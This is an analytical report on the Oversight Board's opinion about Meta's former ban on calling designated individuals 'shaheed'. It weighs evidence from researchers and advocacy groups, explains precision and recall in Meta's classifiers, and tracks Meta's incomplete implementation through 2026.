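Outside researchers can get some removed posts by asking the people who wrote them. For *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen collected 448 Arabic posts that Facebook had deleted, most of them about Israel and the Palestinians, and had ten Arab annotators judge each one. In about 60% of their judgments, the annotators found that the post broke none of Facebook's rules, and in 71% that it should have stayed up. The study appeared a year after the Board's opinion and covered deletions of every kind, so it doesn't give the missing figure for "shaheed".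 Users may also have been more willing to submit posts whose removal they resented, and the annotators did not have Meta's secret list. Still, Magdy and colleagues were able to examine removed posts, which the Board's researchers could not, and they found a wide gap between Facebook's decisions and Arab readers' understanding of its rules.

### Was the ban necessary and proportionate?

The Board applied the human rights test from the Al Jazeera case and again accepted the aim of preventing violence. The ban still had to be able to serve that aim, be the least intrusive way of doing so, and do no more harm than the protection justified.

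There was little evidence that the ban could prevent violence. Neither Meta's earlier review nor the Board's consultations found research showing that calling designated people "shaheed" causes attacks. Meta had found three court cases that linked the word to terrorist offences. One was Asher Abid Khan's. In another, Danish prosecutors used a chat in which Moyed el-Zoebi, whom the court convicted of plotting an attack in Copenhagen, told a relative that he wanted to "die as a Shaheed". Khan and el-Zoebi were both describing the deaths they hoped for, in messages to people they knew. In the third case, an Israeli court convicted the poet Dareen Tatour of incitement over a video in which her poem urged listeners to follow "the caravan of martyrs". The cases are evidence that violent people value the title, but much weaker evidence that a public post honouring a designated individual leads somebody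 else to kill.

The Board also thought Meta could use less intrusive means. Without the ban, Meta would still prohibit glorification, support for designated groups, incitement and hate speech. It could also keep identifying known terrorist material through a database it shares with other companies.

The Board weighed the uncertain benefit against harms that it considered tangible. News organisations might avoid reporting on designated groups for fear of losing their pages. People who live under such a group may have to speak of its dead respectfully for their own safety, even when criticising it. These harms fell mainly on Arabic speakers and on Muslims who speak other languages that have borrowed the word.

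The Board added that the ban might be counterproductive, because the United Nations Development Programme lists exclusion and perceived injustice among the causes of extremism. This argument has the same weakness as Meta's, since nobody had shown that either removing "shaheed" or leaving it up drove anyone to extremism. In the Board's press release *Meta Must Loosen Restriction on Online Speech in Arabic-speaking and Muslim Communities*, co-chair Helle Thorning-Schmidt went further and said the evidence suggested that censorship could marginalise whole populations "while not improving safety at all". But the lack of research does not rule out a link between leaving the word up and extremism. The Board's better argument is that a company that removes this much speech needs a stronger reason than a harm it cannot demonstrate.

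### CyberWell's case for keeping the ban

CyberWell, a non-profit that monitors antisemitism online, argued that Meta should keep the ban, enforce it better and extend it. In CyberWell's submission, *Policy Advisory Opinion 2023-01*, Cohen Montemayor (2023) described a review of more than 300 Facebook posts containing "shaheed". CyberWell searched for the word alone and with terms such as "hero", "commander", "Hamas" and "Jews", and used software to pick out posts likely to be antisemitic. Analysts then checked the results twice.

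The review established that Meta was missing posts it had promised to remove, including one that called Ahmad Yassin, a founder of Hamas, both "shaheed" and "hero". But because CyberWell looked specifically for harmful posts, its sample does not show how common they were. CyberWell reported that 16 of 68 posts containing both "shaheed" and "Jews" were antisemitic, though it acknowledged that the antisemitic claims in its examples had no direct connection with the word "shaheed".

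The examples also differ in whether their removal depended on a special rule on "shaheed". Meta's guidance to moderators listed "hero" as praise in its own right, so they could have removed the tribute to Yassin without such a rule. Another post mourned two Islamic Jihad commanders, Taysir al-Jabari and Khaled Mansour, as "shaheed", and the words CyberWell quoted contain no other obvious praise. The old ban clearly covered that post, but under the Board's rule, Meta would need to find a signal of violence or decide that the user's intent was unclear before removing it.

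Cohen Montemayor also wanted Meta to act against praise for attackers who belonged to no listed group. Meta already listed some of them as perpetrators of attacks it had designated, but this left out the perpetrators of other attacks.

CyberWell made its most serious objection after the opinion. CyberWell's *Shaheed* (2024) agreed that the word has legitimate uses, but pointed out that the Board was relying on Meta's other rules to catch glorification and that Meta enforced them badly. Its new examples included posts honouring Saleh al-Arouri, a founding commander of Hamas's military wing. A simple ban on the word does let moderators remove a post even when they fail to recognise the glorification in it. But these posts had stayed up while the ban was in force, so keeping it would not have solved the problem either.

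### The Board's minority

A minority of the Board disagreed with the recommendation. Some members wanted to keep the ban because terrorist organisations use "shaheed" to glorify killers, which can encourage others to join them. They accepted that the ban would limit freedom of expression to some extent. Others stressed that nobody had adequate data on how much harm the word caused or how many harmless posts Meta was removing, and they preferred to err on the side of safety. Some favoured option two as a compromise, although it would be difficult to run.

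The majority replied that the possible cumulative harm of more such posts did not outweigh the damage the ban was already doing, especially as Meta would keep its other restrictions. It rejected option two because Meta expected that option to cause extra mistakes.

The minority was right that data was missing. Meta had admitted to over-enforcement without measuring it, and the study of 12,000 posts could not make up for that. But missing data does not by itself favour removing posts. Under the human rights standards that the Board consulted, a government must justify its restrictions on speech, so doubt counts against a ban. The Board conceded that a private company may sometimes be stricter than a government, and members could therefore disagree about how much proof Meta needed.

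### The seven recommendations

The Oversight Board made seven recommendations, of which only the first three concern the word itself:

1. Stop presuming that "shaheed" is a violation when it refers to a designated individual or an unnamed member of a designated organisation, and apply the three signals and the policy exceptions.
2. Publish examples of unclear references, including one that combines "shaheed" with a signal of violence.
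3. Give moderators the same rule in their internal guidance.
4. Explain how Meta designates people, groups and events, and regularly publish how many are in each tier and how many it has added or removed.
5. Audit the list regularly and remove anyone who no longer meets the criteria.
6. Explain how Meta measures the accuracy of its moderators and automated systems under this policy, and publish classifier results that people can compare across languages or regions.
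7. Explain how classifiers predict violations, and how Meta decides whether a prediction leads to removal, human review or no action.

In its sixth recommendation, the Board asked for two measures, precision and recall. Precision is the share of the posts a classifier flags that actually break the rule, and recall is the share of all rule-breaking posts that it flags. If 100 posts break a rule and a classifier flags 120 posts, 60 of them correctly, its precision is 60 out of 120, or 50%, and its recall is 60 out of 100, or 60%. 7amleh's complaint about the removal of harmless Arabic posts concerned low precision, and CyberWell's complaint about missed glorification concerned low recall.

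Meta can usually improve precision by accepting lower recall, or the reverse. If it removes only the posts with the classifier's highest confidence scores, precision tends to rise and recall to fall. The Board therefore also asked how Meta sets its thresholds.

An overall precision figure can hide a failure in one language. If a system flags 900 English posts, 855 of them correctly, and 100 Arabic posts, 50 of them correctly, its precision is 95% in English and 50% in Arabic. Its overall precision is 90.5%, so Meta could truthfully report a figure above 90% while half the Arabic removals were mistakes. Meta told the Board that it tested accuracy across a whole policy area and did not test each type of violation separately, so the average could also hide a problem with "shaheed".

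Even separate figures for Arabic would not have shown every problem with the old rule. Meta measures accuracy against its own policy, so removing the road complaint would have counted as correct. A classifier could therefore have had perfect precision and still removed thousands of harmless posts. This is why the Board wanted Meta to change the rule as well as publish the error rates.

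## 7amleh's position, Meta's new rule and other Palestinian cases, 2023–2026

In March 2024, the month of the Board's opinion, Nadim Nashif said that most people called "shaheed" are civilians, and he asked Meta for a more contextual approach. The old rule already allowed the word for civilians who were not on Meta's list, so his point applies mainly to the mistaken removal of such posts by moderators and classifiers, and less to the ban itself. His request was also too general to favour any one proposal, since option two, option three and the Board's rule would all have made Meta consider more context.

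Two days after the opinion appeared, 7amleh's *Digital Rights Weekly Update 22* (2024) included the Board's summary of it without comment. Two other digital rights groups, Access Now and SMEX, welcomed the opinion. Access Now's *A step in the right direction* also called on Meta to publish its full list of dangerous people and organisations, along with any other words it bans under the same policy. SMEX (2024) said the Board had incorporated SMEX's insights.

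### The Combat Antisemitism Movement's objection

The Combat Antisemitism Movement, an advocacy group, condemned the opinion. Its chief executive, Sacha Roytman Dratwa, called "shaheed" "an honorific term for murderers", according to JNS's *Antisemitism watchdog slams Meta’s move to end ban on ‘shaheed’*. He thought the Board might appear to approve the glorification of murder, and gave Osama bin Laden and the Hamas attackers of 7 October as examples of people the word honours. JNS added that Khaled Mansour, a Board member who had criticised the ban in an interview with Al Jazeera, had written "Damn the Zionists" in 2022. That is a reasonable ground to doubt Mansour's neutrality, although he had only one of more than twenty votes.

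Roytman Dratwa's definition leaves out most of the people whom Arabic speakers call "shaheed". His examples are harder to dismiss, because the old rule was meant to cover those people. Under the Board's rule, Meta would still remove a post that called bin Laden "shaheed" beside a picture of him with a rifle, unless a policy exception applied. The same would be true of a post that called the 7 October attackers "shaheed" and mentioned the attack, which Meta has designated. Meta would remove any post that glorified the killings, whether or not it contained the word.

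The disagreement is over a post that contains only bin Laden's name and the honorific. The old rule banned such a post outright, but the Board's rule left it unclear whether it would be allowed. Fortune (2024) reported that Roytman Dratwa objected again in July 2024, when Meta accepted the Board's main recommendations.

### Meta's replies and its test on real posts

Meta answered the seven recommendations in May 2024 but did not yet commit to the new rule. It wanted to find out what would stay up if it ignored the three signals of violence that the Board had dropped, because it had often found those signals in violent posts in earlier research. It also doubted that moderators could apply the policy exceptions consistently. If a post calls a listed man "shaheed" and shows him holding a weapon, a moderator may struggle to decide whether the user is discussing him neutrally.

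Meta then tested the revised guidance on real posts from the markets where it sees the word most. On 2 July it reported initial results: the Board's three signals, together with Meta's other rules, caught most of the potentially harmful content without restricting speech disproportionately. Meta therefore committed to adopting the rule in full.

Meta did not say how many posts it had tested, which markets they came from or how many harmful posts the new rule would miss, so outsiders cannot check the result. The result is still somewhat credible because Meta had proposed the six signals itself and had nothing obvious to gain by finding that three were enough.

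The Oversight Board welcomed the decision and promised to monitor what Meta did next. It also said the old rule had led to millions of users having content unfairly taken down, but it gave no source for the number, and Meta had never published one.

Meta's later progress reports, the most recent from March 2026, give this picture:

| Recommendation | Meta's commitment by July 2024 | What Meta did |
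|---|---|---|
| 1. Adopt the three signals and allow the exceptions | In full | Changed moderators' guidance by October 2024, but had not added the rule to its public policy |
| 2. Publish examples of unclear references | In full | Still preparing them in March 2026 |
| 3. Change moderators' guidance | In full | Finished by October 2024 |
| 4. Explain how it designates people, and publish totals | In part | Published an explanation in November 2024; refused to give totals |
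| 5. Audit the list regularly | In full | Published its criteria for delisting in January 2024; was still finalising the audit that May |
| 6. Explain its accuracy checks, and publish classifier results | In part | Described the checks; refused to publish results by language or region |
| 7. Explain classifiers and their thresholds | In full | Updated several web pages in late 2024 |

### What Meta refused to publish

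Meta declined to say how many people and organisations are in each tier of its list, or how many it adds and removes each year. It argued that such totals would be "data without meaning" and that readers could misinterpret them without the full list. SMEX found this unacceptable, since Meta itself withholds the full list.

SMEX has the better argument here. Meta had already given the Board some totals for 2022, which showed how rarely Meta used its delisting procedure. Yearly figures would show whether the audit Meta promised was removing anyone.

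SMEX also objected to how Meta decides whom to delist. Meta considers removing a person or group only if they are no longer involved in violence or hate, have not become a symbol of either, and are absent from the three United States government lists that Meta uses. A Palestinian organisation that gave up violence would therefore stay on Meta's list for as long as a foreign government, the United States, kept it on one of those three. SMEX regarded this as biased against Muslims and Arabic speakers. Meta's legal position as an American company may explain part of the policy.

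Meta told the Board that it had recently begun checking the accuracy of its decisions separately for different types of violation under the policy. This should help Meta notice if one part of the policy is causing most of the mistakes. But Meta said it did not intend to share classifier results, citing limitations it did not specify, and declared the recommendation complete.

Without results for each language, nobody outside Meta can test either 7amleh's complaint or CyberWell's. According to an Intercept report that 7amleh included in its March digest, Senator Elizabeth Warren had complained that Meta denied discriminating against Palestinian content but would not supply data to support the denial. In its report on the second half of 2024, Meta said it was preparing to give the Board a confidential overview of its accuracy, covering this policy and others. That could help the Board, but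 the overview is confidential, so 7amleh and CyberWell could not use it to test their complaints.

SMEX also complained that Meta had ignored the Board's question about classifier thresholds. Meta later updated its web pages and marked this recommendation complete too, but the thresholds it mentioned were those for restricting accounts. These show how many violations lead to a penalty, but not how high a classifier's confidence score must be before Meta deletes a post.

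SMEX wrote its criticism before the July commitment, and part of it is now outdated. It called Meta's worry about pictures of weapons an excuse for ignoring freedom of expression, but the difficulty was real, as the Board had acknowledged, and Meta later adopted the exceptions anyway. SMEX's complaint that Meta had set no timetable is less outdated.

### The rule for moderators and the rule for users

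Meta has changed how its moderators treat "shaheed" without telling users in its policy. In October 2024, Meta informed the Board confidentially that it had revised the internal guidance, and said it expected to revise the public text in 2025, but it did not do so. On 19 March 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) presented a later Meta progress report, in whose appendix Meta was "still finalizing" the public wording. In October 2026 the policy still did not contain the word "shaheed".

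Meta says it has delayed the update so that it can make several changes to the policy together and keep the text readable. The changes, a number of which the Board has requested in other cases, include a public definition of "references", a clearer account of what counts as social and political discourse, and links to the American lists of terrorist groups. Combining them is sensible because each would help users who want to write about a listed person, but it has also kept a finished rule out of the public policy for more than two years after Meta agreed to it.

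Meta also said in the appendix that the new text will allow users to call dead designated individuals "shaheed" as part of social and political discourse. Meta will remove a post if it contains one of the three signals and is not news reporting, neutral discussion or condemnation. On this description, a bare tribute with no weapon and no mention of an attack should normally stay up. The Board's opinion had left that in doubt.

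Under Meta's public policy, *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals*, however, the company may remove "captionless or positive references" to people in Tier 1 even when they do not glorify violence. The policy also states that Meta removes content by default if the user's intention is unclear. A careful reader could conclude that the tribute is forbidden. The policy does not mention that showing a weapon determines whether such a post is removed, so a user who has heard that Meta lifted the ban could add a photograph of the dead man with his rifle and lose the post.

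In early 2025 Meta began letting people avoid a strike for their first violation by completing a short educational exercise. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) notes that this option excludes the most severe violations, including glorifying dangerous organisations. A journalist whom Meta wrongly accuses of glorification can therefore avoid a strike only by winning an appeal.

The Board has judged Meta more generously than its own standard allows. In its opinion, it said it would consider the first recommendation implemented when Meta publicly updated its policy to explain the three signals. Meta had not finished doing so when the Board, in its annual report, listed "shaheed" among the changes Meta had made and credited the company with "effectively ending the blanket ban". That phrase may well be accurate for what moderators do.

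### A 19.5% increase in widely viewed posts

The Board has published one measurement of the new rule's effect. Its data team searched the Meta Content Library, a database of public posts that Meta opens to approved researchers, for posts that contained "shaheed" and had more than 50,000 views. The average number of such posts per day was 19.5% higher from October 2024 to April 2025, after the change, than from March to August 2024, before it. The team collected 31,498 posts in all, or about 72 a day before the change and 86 a day after it if both periods covered whole months.

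Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* (2025) presents this increase as the impact of the new rule. The evidence does not establish this, because the Board reported no comparison with other words. The increase could have come from events that gave people more reason to write "shaheed", such as Israel's killing of Hamas leader Yahya Sinwar in October 2024, its war with Hezbollah in Lebanon, which continued until late November, and Hezbollah's mass funeral for its leader, Hassan Nasrallah, the following February.

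The count also includes every use of "shaheed", so many of the additional posts may have mourned civilians, which the old rule already allowed. Because the team looked only at posts with more than 50,000 views, it learned little about users with small audiences, who make up most of the people 7amleh tries to help.

A better study would compare "shaheed" with other Arabic words of mourning over the same months. If posts containing "shaheed" increased much more than posts containing the other words, the new rule would be the likely reason. Meta could settle the question more directly by publishing how many posts it removed for the word before and after October 2024, and how many of those it restored on appeal.

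### Gaza, the hostages and "From the River to the Sea"

While still working on the "shaheed" opinion, the Board decided two urgent cases about the war. In one, Meta's automated systems had removed an Instagram video of the aftermath of a strike at or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza City. In the other, Meta had removed a Facebook video of a woman pleading with her captors as they took her hostage on 7 October. Meta restored both videos behind warning screens after the Board selected the cases. In December 2023 the Board agreed that they should stay up, but criticised Meta for excluding them from recommendations to other users. The cases suggest that over-enforcement can harm both sides, since one of the videos was evidence of a crime against an Israeli.

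The Board's next major case about Palestinian speech concerned three Facebook posts containing the phrase "From the River to the Sea". Many people use the slogan to support Palestinian rights, while others hear it as a call to destroy Israel. On 4 September 2024 the Board agreed with Meta's decision to leave the posts up (Columbia Global Freedom of Expression, *Posts That Include From the River to the Sea*, 2024). As with "shaheed", the Board declined to treat the phrase as a violation without looking at the rest of the post.

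The recommendations in that case are more relevant to 7amleh's work than the ruling is. The Board asked Meta to carry out BSR's proposal to track hate speech by target. Those figures would have let 7amleh and its critics argue about trends rather than collections of examples. Meta decided to take no further action, citing limited resources.

The Board also wanted Meta to give researchers, journalists and civil society groups proper access to the Content Library, which had replaced an older tool, CrowdTangle. It proposed a survey to find out whether at least 75% of them could continue their research with the library. Meta described improvements to the library and closed the recommendation as partly implemented, without reporting any survey result. It also cited privacy in refusing to give the Board a list of the researchers who had used CrowdTangle.

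### Government requests and news from armed groups

In its March 2026 report, Meta declared that it had completed the oldest unfinished recommendation from the Al Jazeera case, which was to report on governments' removal requests. It pointed to its reports for the European Union and Türkiye and to case studies of individual requests. The regular figures cover places where local regulation requires Meta to report. They do not include requests from Israel's Cyber Unit, so the extent of Israeli officials' influence is still disputed, as it was five years earlier.

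In a related recommendation, the Board asked Meta to review whether its decisions on government requests showed systematic bias and to publish what it learned. Meta was still considering how to do this and promised another update in the third quarter of 2026.

The Board also returned to the problem behind the Al Jazeera post in a case about speeches from the Syrian conflict. It recommended that Meta be able to suspend the ban on sharing information from listed groups during a war, when civilians may need that information to stay safe. It also raised the possibility of no longer issuing strikes for posts whose purpose was unclear. Either measure could have spared the user who shared the Brigades' ultimatum in 2021. Meta had agreed only to assess the idea.

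### 7amleh's other complaints

On 9 July 2024, a week after accepting the new rule on "shaheed", Meta announced that it would remove more posts attacking "Zionists" where it believed that users meant Jews or Israelis. 7amleh, Jewish Voice for Peace and their partners objected in 7amleh's *Digital Rights Weekly Update 5* (2024) that the change would probably lead Meta to confuse a political ideology with Jewish or Israeli identity. 7amleh's full statement, *Digital Rights Advocates Share Concern over Meta’s Updated Hate Speech Policy*, also called on Meta to remove hateful content against Palestinians, Jews and everyone else on equal terms.

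This is consistent with what Nashif asked for in March. In both disputes, 7amleh wanted Meta to work out what a user meant before removing a post. The difficulty in both is that moderators who give users the benefit of the doubt will sometimes leave up attacks on Jews that use the word "Zionist" or tributes to killers that use "shaheed".

7amleh has also continued to press for more removals. During the war it launched the Violence Indicator, a language model that monitors Hebrew posts for hate speech and violence against Palestinians. 7amleh's observatory recorded 4,400 digital rights violations in 2023, according to the group's March 2024 digest, and 3,452 in 2025.

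The fall cannot be attributed to Meta's new rule, because the 2023 total includes the first months of the war, when people had far more to report, and most of the 2025 reports were not about removals. Without knowing how many of the 2025 censorship cases involved "shaheed", nobody can use them to tell whether moderators are following the new guidance.
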